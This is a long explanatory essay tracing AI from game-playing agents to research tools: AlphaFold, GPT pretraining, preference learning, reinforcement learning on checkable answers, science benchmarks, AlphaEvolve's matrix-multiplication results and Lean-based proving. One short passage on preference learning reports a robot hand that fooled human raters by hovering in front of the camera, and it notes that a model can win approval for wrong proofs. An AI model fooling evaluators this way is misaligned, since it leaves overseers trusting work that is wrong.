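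Kohli lists three features that made protein folding suitable for AI: a vast number of possible structures, a clear and measurable goal, and plenty of training data. Go has the first two, and CASP gave proteins something like a game score. Training data was the new requirement, and biologists had already collected enough of it.

Without DeepMind, other groups would probably have matched its 2018 result within a CASP round or so, since AlQuraishi thought that combining two academic methods would have come close. It is less likely that they would have matched AlphaFold 2 as quickly, because the second-best predictions for the hardest targets in 2020 still scored below 60. David Baker's group at the University of Washington, which came second that year according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*, approached AlphaFold 2's accuracy by mid-2021 with its own network, but only after hearing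 DeepMind describe its main ideas at the CASP14 meeting. Researchers with no background in Go programs could use those ideas, but they might not have found them as soon on their own.

### From a test result to everyday use

DeepMind published the method and its code in July 2021. That month, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* extended the predictions to the full set of human proteins. Only 35% of these had any measured structure, and it often covered just a fragment of the protein. DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute put the predictions in a free database. By late 2023 it had grown to cover more than 214 million sequences, as Varadi, Bertoni and colleagues report in *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024* (2023). Biologists could look up a protein without running the program, which must have helped AlphaFold spread.

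AlphaFold spread very fast. In September 2023, Rothman, a cell biologist at Yale, wrote that every laboratory he knew was using it. That same month, in *AlphaFold developers Demis Hassabis and John Jumper share the 2023 Albert Lasker*, a piece on a medical research prize, Sosnick (2023) reported hearing "I alphafolded it" almost every day. According to Kohli, the database has three million users in 190 countries. In 2024 Hassabis and Jumper shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Baker, who received his part for designing new proteins.

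These are good reasons to think AlphaFold is in routine use, but they do not measure how much more biologists have discovered because of it. A count of users includes people who looked up one protein and never came back. Measuring the effect on discovery would require comparing similar laboratories, or similar proteins, with and without the predictions.

### What AlphaFold does not predict well

AlphaFold 2 relies on comparing a protein's sequence with related sequences. Its accuracy falls substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 of them, and beyond about 100, extra ones add little. When Jumper and colleagues removed two large sequence databases, the average CASP14 score fell by 6.1 points. Most proteins hardly changed, but a few lost more than 20 points. The program is also much less accurate on proteins whose shape depends mainly on contact with other, different proteins.

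Even an accurate prediction shows a protein in only one shape. Many proteins change shape as they work, and some fold only when they bind to another molecule. Lupas and colleagues place these movements outside AlphaFold 2's scope, along with the path a chain takes as it folds and the partners it recognises. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, but Kohli still considers how proteins change shape and what they do to be open problems. CASP has also moved on to harder questions. *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024* (Kryshtafovych, Milostan and colleagues, 2025) includes among its keywords alternative shapes of the same protein, proteins bound to small molecules, and RNA.

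AlphaFold has not given biologists a theory of folding either. Rothman compares it to Kepler's laws, which predicted where the planets would go before Newton explained why. The lack of a theory hardly matters for many uses, since someone who needs an enzyme's shape can work with a prediction that nobody fully understands.

### Milestone dates for AlphaFold

The dates for the first confirmed result and for routine use require some judgement. CASP's assessors checked AlphaFold's predictions in 2018, but against structures that laboratories could measure without its help. The membrane receptor is a better candidate for the first confirmed result, because the researchers who held the data had been unable to solve its structure. Routine use must have begun between the July 2021 release and the September 2023 descriptions of everyday use, and the table gives the later date. That cautious choice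 puts routine use about seven and a half years after the match in Seoul and less than three years after AlphaFold 2 reached expert level.

| Milestone | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | December 2018 | AlphaFold comes first on the hardest targets at CASP13 |
| Expert level | November 2020 | CASP14 results show nearly two-thirds of predictions comparable to laboratory structures |
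| First result confirmed by outsiders | Second half of 2020 | Lupas and colleagues solve the membrane receptor with an AlphaFold 2 prediction |
| Routine use by scientists | By September 2023 | Rothman and Sosnick describe everyday use in laboratories |

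## Language models: from predicting text to answering research questions

AlphaFold could only predict protein structures, and AlphaZero needed a new network for each game. In 2016 OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, set out to train a single agent to do any task a person can do on a computer, and it expected to do this by training the agent on games and other software. The models that now help with research came largely from a much smaller OpenAI project that trained a network to predict text.

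### Gym, Universe and Dota 2

In April 2016 OpenAI released Gym, a free toolkit that let researchers try a reinforcement learning method on many environments with the same few commands. *OpenAI Gym* (2016) lists a collection of Atari games among the earlier benchmarks that the toolkit drew on. Gym became the standard in its field, and *Gymnasium* (2024) describes a maintained version of it.

Universe, released that December, was much more ambitious. The agent saw the pixels on a screen and operated a virtual keyboard and mouse, so almost any program could serve as an environment. The first thousand environments were mostly simple browser games, along with tasks such as clicking a particular button. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) noted that AlphaGo could beat you at Go, but you couldn't explain the rules of another board game to it and expect it to play. OpenAI hoped that an agent with experience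 of many tasks would learn new ones quickly. Jack Clark, who worked there, concluded in *Import AI* (2016) that the next contest in AI would be over "environments and computation, rather than static datasets". For the next few years, however, the largest gains came from a static dataset, the text of the internet.

A Universe agent learned a fast version of Pong in an hour. Web pages were harder, because random clicking rarely completes a task and so rarely earns a reward. OpenAI got the agent to complete some of these tasks by having it copy people first. Only 100 of the 1,000 browser games came with a reward. OpenAI eventually dropped Universe in favour of Retro, a library for older video games.

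Andrej Karpathy, who worked on the web tasks, told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that the field's years of training agents on games were "a misstep" and that his own project had been "way too early". He thinks an agent that starts from nothing almost never finds the reward, so it needs to be built on a language model. He was judging with hindsight, but his view fits what happened on the web tasks.

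OpenAI's other big games project was on Dota 2, in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which learned mainly by playing against itself, starting in June 2018. It took about 20,000 actions in a game, compared with about 150 moves in Go, and saw only the parts of the map near its own side. In April 2019 it beat the world champions 2–0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, though this includes 3,140 games that people abandoned. It could play only 17 of the 117 heroes, and it received about 16,000 numbers describing the game instead of a picture.

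OpenAI Five took ten months to train and could play only one game. When the game's publisher changed the rules, the team had to adapt the network by hand to avoid starting the training again. Berner and colleagues credit the system's success mainly to running existing methods on far more computers, an approach that would soon work for text too.

### From Amazon reviews to GPT-3

Four months after the launch of Universe, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) described a network trained only to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. Training took a month on four graphics chips. The researchers found that one of the 4,096 numbers in the network's running memory tracked whether a review was favourable, although nobody had labelled any reviews for the network. That number alone classified film reviews as positive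 or negative with 92.3% accuracy, and using all 4,096 raised the accuracy to only 92.9%. When the researchers fixed the number at its positive setting, the network generated praise, including "Best hammock ever!"

The network did slightly worse than a simple word-counting method on a large set of business reviews. Radford and colleagues suggested that this was partly because its training text was only about products and didn't discuss hospitality or atmosphere. The obvious remedy was to train a larger network on more varied text.

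OpenAI built a series of such models, called GPT, starting in 2018. GPT-3, from May 2020, had 175 billion adjustable numbers, roughly 2,000 times as many as the review network, and was trained on web pages, books and Wikipedia. It used nearly five times as much computing as OpenAI Five. If a user typed in a few examples of a task, GPT-3 could often do the next one with no further training. Training on text had given OpenAI a limited version of what it had wanted from Universe.

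Some people worked on both approaches. Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever co-wrote both the review paper and the Dota 2 paper. Universe's credits include Clark, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, all of whom later co-founded Anthropic. Claude is therefore linked to OpenAI's work on games, at least through these people.

### How pretraining works

*Pretraining* is the first and broadest stage of training a language model. A program cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each point, the network gives a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts the network to reduce the *loss*:

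L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

T is the number of tokens in the text, xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the network gave that token based on the earlier ones. Σ is the sum over all positions. The loss is low when the network gives high probabilities to the tokens that come next.

The training text might include the sentence "Copper sulfate dissolves in water to give a blue solution." After the words "to give a", the network might give "clear" a probability of 30% and "blue" 20%. The next word is "blue", so this position adds −log 0.2, or 1.61, to the sum. If training raises the probability of "blue" to 80%, the position adds only 0.22. People don't have to label the text, because it already contains the correct next word.

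A network that has stored the colour of copper sulfate is better at predicting a sentence that mentions it. Learning a method can also reduce prediction error. Sentences like "the train covered 150 km in 3 hours, so its average speed was 50 km/h" appear with different numbers in different texts, so remembering earlier ones helps little. A network that can divide will predict the speed more reliably.

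The network also has too little room to memorise everything. Patel worked out that one version of Llama 3, a model from Meta, had about 0.07 bits of storage for each of the 15 trillion tokens in its training text. The model would do best to store what is useful across many texts, including general facts and ways of solving problems. Karpathy calls the resulting knowledge a "hazy recollection" of the internet. He thinks models may rely on it too much, which makes them worse at anything unlike what they have read.

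The formula doesn't measure whether a text is true, so if most texts repeat the same mistake, the network lowers its loss by predicting it. Scientific papers also leave out most failed attempts, so a network trains on many finished arguments but far fewer examples of someone searching for one.

In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported *scaling laws*, formulas for how the loss falls as models grow. Loss fell roughly in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is the amount of computing, so ten times the computing reduced the loss by about 11%. This made it much easier to justify training a very large model, although the formulas did not predict which skills it would have. Scaling laws for pretraining are now mainly of historical interest. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) treats pretraining on ever more data as the dominant approach from 2019 to 2024, and Sutskever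 dates an "age of scaling" from 2020 to 2025, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). Companies still pretrain their models, but they now follow pretraining with a great deal of reinforcement learning.

### Learning from human preferences

A pretrained language model continues text. If a user types a question, the model may answer it or produce more questions, since either could come next on a web page. The method that made language models answer more dependably came from work on simulated robots and Atari games.

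In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train agents towards goals that are hard to write down as a score, such as doing a backflip. A person watched two clips of a simulated robot, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A second network, called the *reward model*, learned to predict these choices by giving each clip a score R:

P(person prefers A to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

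If clip A scores 2 and clip B scores 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that the person prefers A. Reinforcement learning then trained the robot to earn high scores from the reward model, while the person kept comparing new clips. The robot learned its backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took the person less than an hour. In the same experiments, agents learned several Atari games without access to the game's score.

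OpenAI later replaced the clips with pairs of written answers. In early 2022, it reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT, released that November, used much the same method. For the reinforcement learning step, OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm it had used to train OpenAI Five. So the methods that researchers developed on game-playing agents proved useful for language models, even if the agents themselves were a misstep.

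A system rewarded according to people's preferences can learn to fool them. In one of the 2017 experiments, a robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be holding the object. A language model can likewise earn approval for a wrong proof that looks right, so preferences are a poor way to verify research.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Researchers found in 2022 that language models solved more problems when prompted to show intermediate steps. In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. The training rewarded steps that led to correct answers. OpenAI published few details of its method, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own in January 2025.

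One training step starts with a problem whose answer is already known, say 391. The model writes eight solutions, choosing its tokens partly at random so that the solutions differ. A checking program looks at the final answers and finds that two of the eight are 391. Those two earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, so the average reward is 0.25. The training program then compares each solution's reward, r, with the average:

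A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are, is 0.43, so A is about 1.73 for each correct solution and −0.58 for each wrong one. The program adjusts the network to make every token in the correct solutions slightly more likely and every token in the wrong ones slightly less likely. As in PPO, a limit stops one step from changing the probabilities too much. The model then moves on to other problems.

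This is close to how AlphaGo's policy network improved through self-play, though there is no opponent or tree search. The method also has the weakness the Atari agent had on Montezuma's Revenge. If all eight solutions are wrong, every reward equals the average and the network learns nothing from the problem. Pretraining largely avoids this, because a network trained on a lot of mathematics will solve some problems on its first few tries, whereas the agents in Universe had no such pretraining.

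Language models also address the difficulty of listing every possible action. GPT-3 chose from about 50,000 tokens at each step, and any experiment or definition that someone can put into words is a sequence of those tokens.

DeepSeek reported that one model, trained without any human-written solutions after pretraining, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on problems from a difficult American school mathematics competition. But a program that checks only the final answer will also reward a lucky guess. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, such models can automate a field only if they have enough knowledge of it and their answers can be checked exactly.

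### Scores on science questions

GPQA, a test from November 2023, has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, even with access to the web and more than half an hour for each question. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, got about 39%, and random guessing would get 25%.

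Companies usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 questions that both expert checkers got right and most non-experts got wrong. In September 2024, OpenAI reported a score of about 77% for o1, compared with about 70% for the experts it had recruited. Language models had reached expert level on this test ten months after it came out.

Humanity's Last Exam, released in January 2025 by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, is a harder test. Nearly 1,000 contributors wrote its 2,500 questions on subjects from mathematics to classics. The best models scored about 9% at launch. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) collects the scores that companies were reporting by December 2025.

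| Test | Best score at launch | Best score in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (Diamond in 2025) | about 39%, November 2023 | 93.8%, Gemini 3 Deep Think |
| Humanity's Last Exam | about 9%, January 2025 | 41.0%, Gemini 3 Deep Think |

The December figures come from the developers, and several generations of models have come out since. GPQA can't measure much further progress, because a model that scores 94% has little room to improve and some of the questions it misses may have faulty answers. The questions have also been on the internet since 2023, so they may have been in the models' training data.

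Scores on Humanity's Last Exam started low partly because the organisers rejected questions that leading models of the time could answer. Almost any new model was therefore likely to do better. Some of the exam's official answers are also doubtful. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with published research. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Physicists had made only a few atoms of this element, and it may not be a gas.

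Both tests show that models gained a great deal of scientific knowledge in about two years. But each question has an answer somebody already knows, and choosing among four options is very different from finding a new result. Newer tests come closer to research. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, cites one in which a model must run experiments to work out how a simulated system behaves.

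### Back to simple games

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small puzzle games for testing AI. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and has at most seven kinds of action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a square. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The foundation tried each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two of them finished every level.

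The score depends on how many actions the player needs:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If a person needs 10 actions and a model needs 100, the model gets 1% for the level. Later levels count for more. The foundation stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as a person needs. The original Atari agent would have scored close to zero, because it needed millions of frames to learn anything.

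At launch, the best language model scored 0.5%. The first reports, such as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, gave 0.37%, but the foundation later revised its figures. The scores below come from the foundation's standard setup, which is the same for every company's models. The last score is from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the foundation's annual results.

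| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| By December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

The early failure was partly due to memory, because the standard setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action. When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and summarise older material, its score rose from 7.8% to 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% with a similar setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with this kind of memory, the model used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels.

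Companies may also have trained their models on similar puzzles once the format was public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 beat its predecessor by much less on a private set of puzzle games than on ARC-AGI-3. When one of those games combined rules in an unfamiliar way, Opus 5 did worse than the older model. The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months probably overstates how quickly models got better at unfamiliar games in general.

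GPT-6 Astra played by keeping compact notes on the objects, the rules it had worked out and its plans, rather than by trial and error over millions of games. In a separate test where it could also run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze-like game, added rules for the guards and patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. OpenAI had hoped for something fairly close to this from Universe almost ten years earlier, but GPT-6 Astra had first learned from an enormous amount of text.

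Language models were contributing to research before they could play unfamiliar games well. *ARC-AGI-3* mentions a physics result that an automated system of language models discovered in late 2025, a few months before the best model scored 0.5% on the games. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* pointed out that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open for decades, but had done badly on these games. Even with better memory, it scored only 38.3%. Models therefore didn't need to be good at unfamiliar games to do useful research. It is harder to know whether the field could have skipped games altogether, since researchers developed and tested much of the reinforcement learning behind these models on Atari games and simulated robots, though simulated robots alone might have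 been enough.

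## Discovering algorithms: one problem, two generations of systems

DeepMind has used both a game-playing agent and a language model to look for ways to multiply *matrices*, or grids of numbers, in fewer steps. Computers multiply matrices constantly, for instance to draw graphics and run neural networks. Unlike AlphaFold, the first system took its method directly from the game-playing agents.

### Strassen's seven multiplications

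The school method for multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices, A and B, combines each row of A with each column of B. The top right entry of the answer, C, is:

c₁₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂

C has four entries and each takes two multiplications, which makes eight. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Two of his products are:

p₁ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)

p₂ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂

Adding p₁ and p₂ cancels the a₁₁b₂₂ terms and leaves c₁₂. This alone saves no multiplications, but p₁ is also part of c₂₂, and p₂ is part of c₁₁. Sharing products this way produces all four entries with seven multiplications, though it requires 18 additions and subtractions instead of 4. Other mathematicians later proved that six multiplications are not enough, as *Neural Learning of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* (2026) recounts.

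The trade is worthwhile when the entries are large matrices, which take much longer to multiply than to add. A 4-by-4 matrix is also a 2-by-2 matrix of 2-by-2 blocks. Strassen's method needs seven products of blocks, and each takes seven ordinary multiplications, so the total is 49 instead of 64.

Large matrices can be split into blocks repeatedly, so a small saving at each level compounds. If a method multiplies k-by-k matrices with r multiplications, the work for n-by-n matrices grows in proportion to n raised to the power log_k r. This exponent is about 2.81 for Strassen's method and 3 for the school method. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns can be split into a 4-by-4 grid of blocks six times, so using 48 multiplications instead of 49 at each level would save about 12% of the multiplications.

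### AlphaTensor's game

Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) described AlphaTensor, an agent built on AlphaZero, in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*. They turned the search for better ways to multiply matrices into a single-player game.

The board is a cube of numbers, with one position for every combination of an entry of A, an entry of B and an entry of C. A position holds a 1 if the product of its entries from A and B is one of the terms that add up to its entry of C, and a 0 if it isn't. The cube has 64 positions and 8 ones for 2-by-2 matrices, and 4,096 positions and 64 ones for 4-by-4 matrices.

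Each move is one multiplication. The player chooses a weighted sum of entries of A, a weighted sum of entries of B, and how much of their product to add to each entry of C. The program then subtracts this contribution from the cube. When every position holds 0, the moves together supply exactly the products required for C, so they form a correct algorithm. The player loses one point per move, so the method with the fewest multiplications gets the highest score. A player that reaches the move limit before every position holds 0 gets an extra penalty, based on an estimate of how many more moves it would have needed.

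The school method clears a single 1 with each move and finishes in eight moves. Strassen's p₁ clears one 1 but puts non-zero numbers in three positions that held zeros, so the board goes from eight to ten non-zero positions. A player that always cleared as many positions as it could would miss Strassen's method, so looking ahead helps.

AlphaTensor used AlphaZero's tree search with almost the same formula for choosing which moves to explore. But the game usually offers more than a trillion possible moves at each step, so the network suggested a sample of them instead of rating every one. Solving a cube is hard but making one from a known solution is easy, so Fawzi and colleagues generated 5 million solved examples at random and trained the network on these as well as on its own games. They also had it play in about 100,000 equivalent versions of the problem. Google DeepMind (2022) listed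 the network design, the artificial data and the use of symmetries among the components it had to develop for this one domain.

After about a week of training, AlphaTensor had matched or beaten the best known method for every size up to 5 by 5. Its most famous result was a method for 4-by-4 matrices that uses 47 multiplications. The method works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. Terms that appear twice cancel out there but not in ordinary arithmetic, so for matrices of whole numbers the method would show only whether each entry of the answer is even or odd. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor's best methods for this size used 49 multiplications, and it found more than 14,000 distinct ones. It improved on the best known methods for some other sizes, such as 4-by-5 times 5-by-5, where it cut the count from 80 to 76.

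The researchers also tried rewarding speed on a particular chip. The resulting methods multiplied large matrices 10–20% faster than commonly used ones on an Nvidia graphics chip and a Google AI chip, according to the trade publication ActuIA. A method tuned for one chip did less well on the other.

In June 2023 DeepMind published AlphaDev, which applied a similar agent to sorting. Each move added a machine instruction to a short program, and the score depended on whether the program sorted its test inputs correctly and how fast it ran. A standard library for the C++ programming language adopted AlphaDev's routines for sorting a few items, and many programmers now use them without knowing it.

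### Rewriting programs with a language model

Researchers had to invent a board and a set of moves for AlphaTensor's problem. FunSearch, which DeepMind published in December 2023, needed neither. It used a language model to rewrite a short program, ran the new version, scored the result and fed the better versions back to the model. In one success, it found 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, beating the previous record of 496.

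AlphaEvolve, from May 2025, extended the idea. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) compare it with FunSearch in *AlphaEvolve*. FunSearch rewrote a single function of 10 to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve could rewrite hundreds of lines across a whole file. AlphaEvolve also needed thousands of attempts rather than millions, and it did better with stronger language models, whereas FunSearch gained nothing from a larger one.

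Suppose a mathematician wants to know how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping, a question known as the kissing number problem. She writes a scoring program that checks the positions of the spheres and counts them. She also supplies a starting program, which can be very crude. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

1. It picks an earlier program from its database, along with a few others as inspiration.
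2. It gives them to a language model with their scores and asks for a change to the code.
3. It runs the changed program and scores what comes out.
4. It stores the program and its score for later rounds.

The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the highest scorers, because a program with a mediocre score may contain an idea that is useful in a later one. In the 11-dimensional version of the problem, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record.

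Novikov and colleagues tested which parts mattered by removing them one at a time. Results on matrix multiplication were clearly worse when the model always started from the original program or when they used only a small language model.

### Forty-eight multiplications

For matrix multiplication, the language model improved a program that searches for algorithms, rather than writing the algorithm itself. The program searched by gradient descent, the method the 2018 AlphaFold used to find protein shapes. Its score depended on the lowest number of multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number from different random starts. Over 15 rounds of changes, the model added random noise to help the search explore and a penalty that pushed the coefficients towards whole or half numbers. The scoring program rounded the coefficients before checking them, so an algorithm that was only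 approximately right could not pass.

The search found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices with 48 multiplications, using complex numbers, which include the square root of −1. Novikov and colleagues called this the first improvement in 56 years on Strassen's method, which uses 49. They acknowledge that methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but those don't work on blocks, so they don't help multiply larger matrices.

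*A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, June 2025) converts AlphaEvolve's method to ordinary fractions and points to an earlier announcement of a similar result. *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (2026) finds that the same kind of conversion cannot remove the complex numbers from a second 48-multiplication method. AlphaEvolve may therefore not have been the first to reach 48 multiplications, but its method turned out to be more useful.

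| Multiplications, 4-by-4 | Exponent | Where it works | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3 | Any numbers | School method |
| 49 | 2.807 | Any numbers | Strassen, 1969 |
| 48 | 2.793 | Complex numbers; fractions after conversion | AlphaEvolve, 2025 |
| 47 | 2.777 | Arithmetic modulo 2 | AlphaTensor, 2022 |

Fewer multiplications do not guarantee a faster program. The first fractional version needed 315 other operations. It would beat the usual version of Strassen's method only on matrices with more than 10¹⁷ rows, if every operation is counted and only the largest term is kept. Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026), in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*, cut the 315 to 204, which lowers the break-even point to about a million rows. If both methods first convert their inputs into a more convenient form, the break-even point falls to a few thousand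 rows. Most of the practical value of AlphaEvolve's discovery has therefore come from later work by people.

### What the language model replaced

AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve both generate candidates, score them automatically and build on the good ones. David Silver helped to create both AlphaZero and AlphaTensor, and four of AlphaTensor's authors also worked on AlphaEvolve.

AlphaEvolve uses a language model in place of AlphaTensor's specially designed game and the network trained to play it. AlphaTensor's network could work only on three-dimensional arrays of numbers, whereas a language model can propose changes to any program. AlphaEvolve therefore needs only a new starting program and a new way to score results for each problem. It also outperformed AlphaTensor on matrix multiplication, setting new records for 14 sizes of matrix.

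However, AlphaEvolve's result for 4-by-4 matrices is partly due to a wider choice of numbers, so it does not show how much the language models contributed. AlphaTensor chose its coefficients from a short list of whole numbers, such as −2 to 2. According to *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication*, no change of coordinates can make all the coefficients in AlphaEvolve's method whole numbers. AlphaTensor therefore could not have found this method using such a list.

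### Open problems and Google's data centres

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75% and beat it on about 20%. Some gains were tiny. On a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1955, for example, it lowered a bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924. External mathematicians, including Terence Tao, suggested most of the problems on which it made new discoveries and advised how to set them up, so the 20% is not a success rate for open problems in general.

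Setting up a problem can also take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use AlphaEvolve, reports that the experts spent many months finding the constraints and scores that led the system to valid solutions.

The industrial results are easier to value, although Google measured them itself. AlphaEvolve wrote a short rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The rule favours machines where the job would take up similar shares of the free memory and free processor time, so that a machine doesn't run out of one while it still has plenty of the other. It recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Google preferred it to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning partly because engineers could read and debug it. Another AlphaEvolve program sped up a key operation in training Gemini, Google's language model,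 by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. A third result, a simplified chip circuit, was less impressive, since Google's other design tools independently found the same saving.

People outside Google have reproduced some of AlphaEvolve's results with their own systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source program that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems, using language models anyone can download. Google now offers AlphaEvolve to customers, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*.

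This line of work reached its first three milestones in October 2022. A new record both demonstrates what a system can do and compares it with experts, and anyone can check the record by multiplying out the terms. Within days of AlphaTensor's publication, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer improved one of its methods for 5-by-5 matrices from 96 multiplications to 95. Routine use is harder to date. The open-source versions and the Google product suggest that it has begun, but they don't show how many scientists rely on such systems.

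### Problems without a score

Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automated evaluator. This rules out most laboratory work, where a person has to carry out the experiment. Even in computing, automated scoring was sometimes not enough. When AlphaEvolve sped up another part of Google's language-model code, the scoring program compared the new code's output with the original's on random inputs, and human experts then had to confirm that the new code was correct for all possible inputs.

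The score also has to show which failed attempts are closer to a solution. An arrangement of 590 spheres falls short of the record, but the search can improve on it. If the score stays at 0 until the problem is solved, the search has no basis for choosing among attempts, as in Montezuma's Revenge.

The largest recent advance in matrix multiplication was on a problem that AlphaEvolve's scoring does not suit. Mathematicians want to know the lowest exponent that any method can approach as matrices grow. By 2020 they had shown that it was below 2.37286, only 0.00001 lower than the 2014 figure, according to *Finding Faster Matrix Multiplication Algorithms with Reinforcement Learning*, a set of course slides. In 2026 OpenAI proved that it is at most 9/4, or 2.25. A method for 4-by-4 blocks would need to use at most 22 multiplications to match that.

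*Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified version of the argument. It starts from polynomial multiplication, which is known to need few multiplications, and shows that it contains enough matrix multiplication to limit the number needed there too. A program can count the multiplications in a method for one size of matrix, but this claim covers every size, so it needs a proof. Doğan and colleagues also wrote their proof in Lean, which can check a finished argument but does not measure how close an unfinished one is to working.

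## Mathematical proof: from olympiad problems to the Riemann Hypothesis

The first AI system to find Lean proofs of very hard school problems developed directly from DeepMind's work on games. Language models then surpassed it, and within 28 months of that system's debut, one of them had helped prove the Riemann Hypothesis.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean displays what remains to be proved, called the *goal*. The user types a command, called a *tactic*, and Lean displays the new goal. One of de Moura's examples is the claim that the square of an odd number is odd. A number n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k. A proof could go like this:

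1. Assume that n is odd, so n = 2k + 1. The goal is now to show that (2k + 1)(2k + 1) is odd.
2. Offer 2k² + 2k as the whole number that the definition requires. The goal is now (2k + 1)(2k + 1) = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1.
3. Call an algebra tactic. It multiplies out both sides, gets 4k² + 4k + 1 each time, and no goals remain.

Steps 1 and 3 are routine, but Step 2 takes some thought because the user could offer any expression, and a wrong one leaves a goal that nobody can prove.

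Lean then assembles the whole proof in a very basic logical language, and a small program called the *kernel* checks that every step follows from the axioms. *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Freer and Subramanian (2026), describes this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow, wherever it came from, including a language model's guess or a buggy tactic. Two obvious ways to cheat are to write "sorry" in place of a missing step and to add a convenient new axiom, so anyone checking a Lean proof looks for both.

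### AlphaProof at the 2024 olympiad

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2024, searched for proofs much as AlphaZero searched for moves. A neural network took the goal as input, suggested tactics and estimated how many more steps the proof would need. A tree search tried the suggestions, and the proof assistant Lean returned the new goal after each one. Each step subtracted a point from the score, so shorter proofs scored higher. Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaProof had no opponent, but when a tactic split a goal into several cases, the search had to prove all of them.

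AlphaZero could practise by playing itself, but a theorem prover needs theorems to practise on. AlphaProof's network trained first on code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 proof steps that people had written in Lean. The researchers also collected about a million problems in ordinary language and had a version of Gemini translate them into about 80 million Lean statements for practice. Many of the translations were wrong, but this did little harm because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated statement, and Lean could check the attempt. The network then trained on the successful attempts and got better at guiding the search.

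On the hardest problems, AlphaProof kept learning during the test. It generated hundreds of thousands of variations of each problem, such as special cases, and trained on them until it could solve the original.

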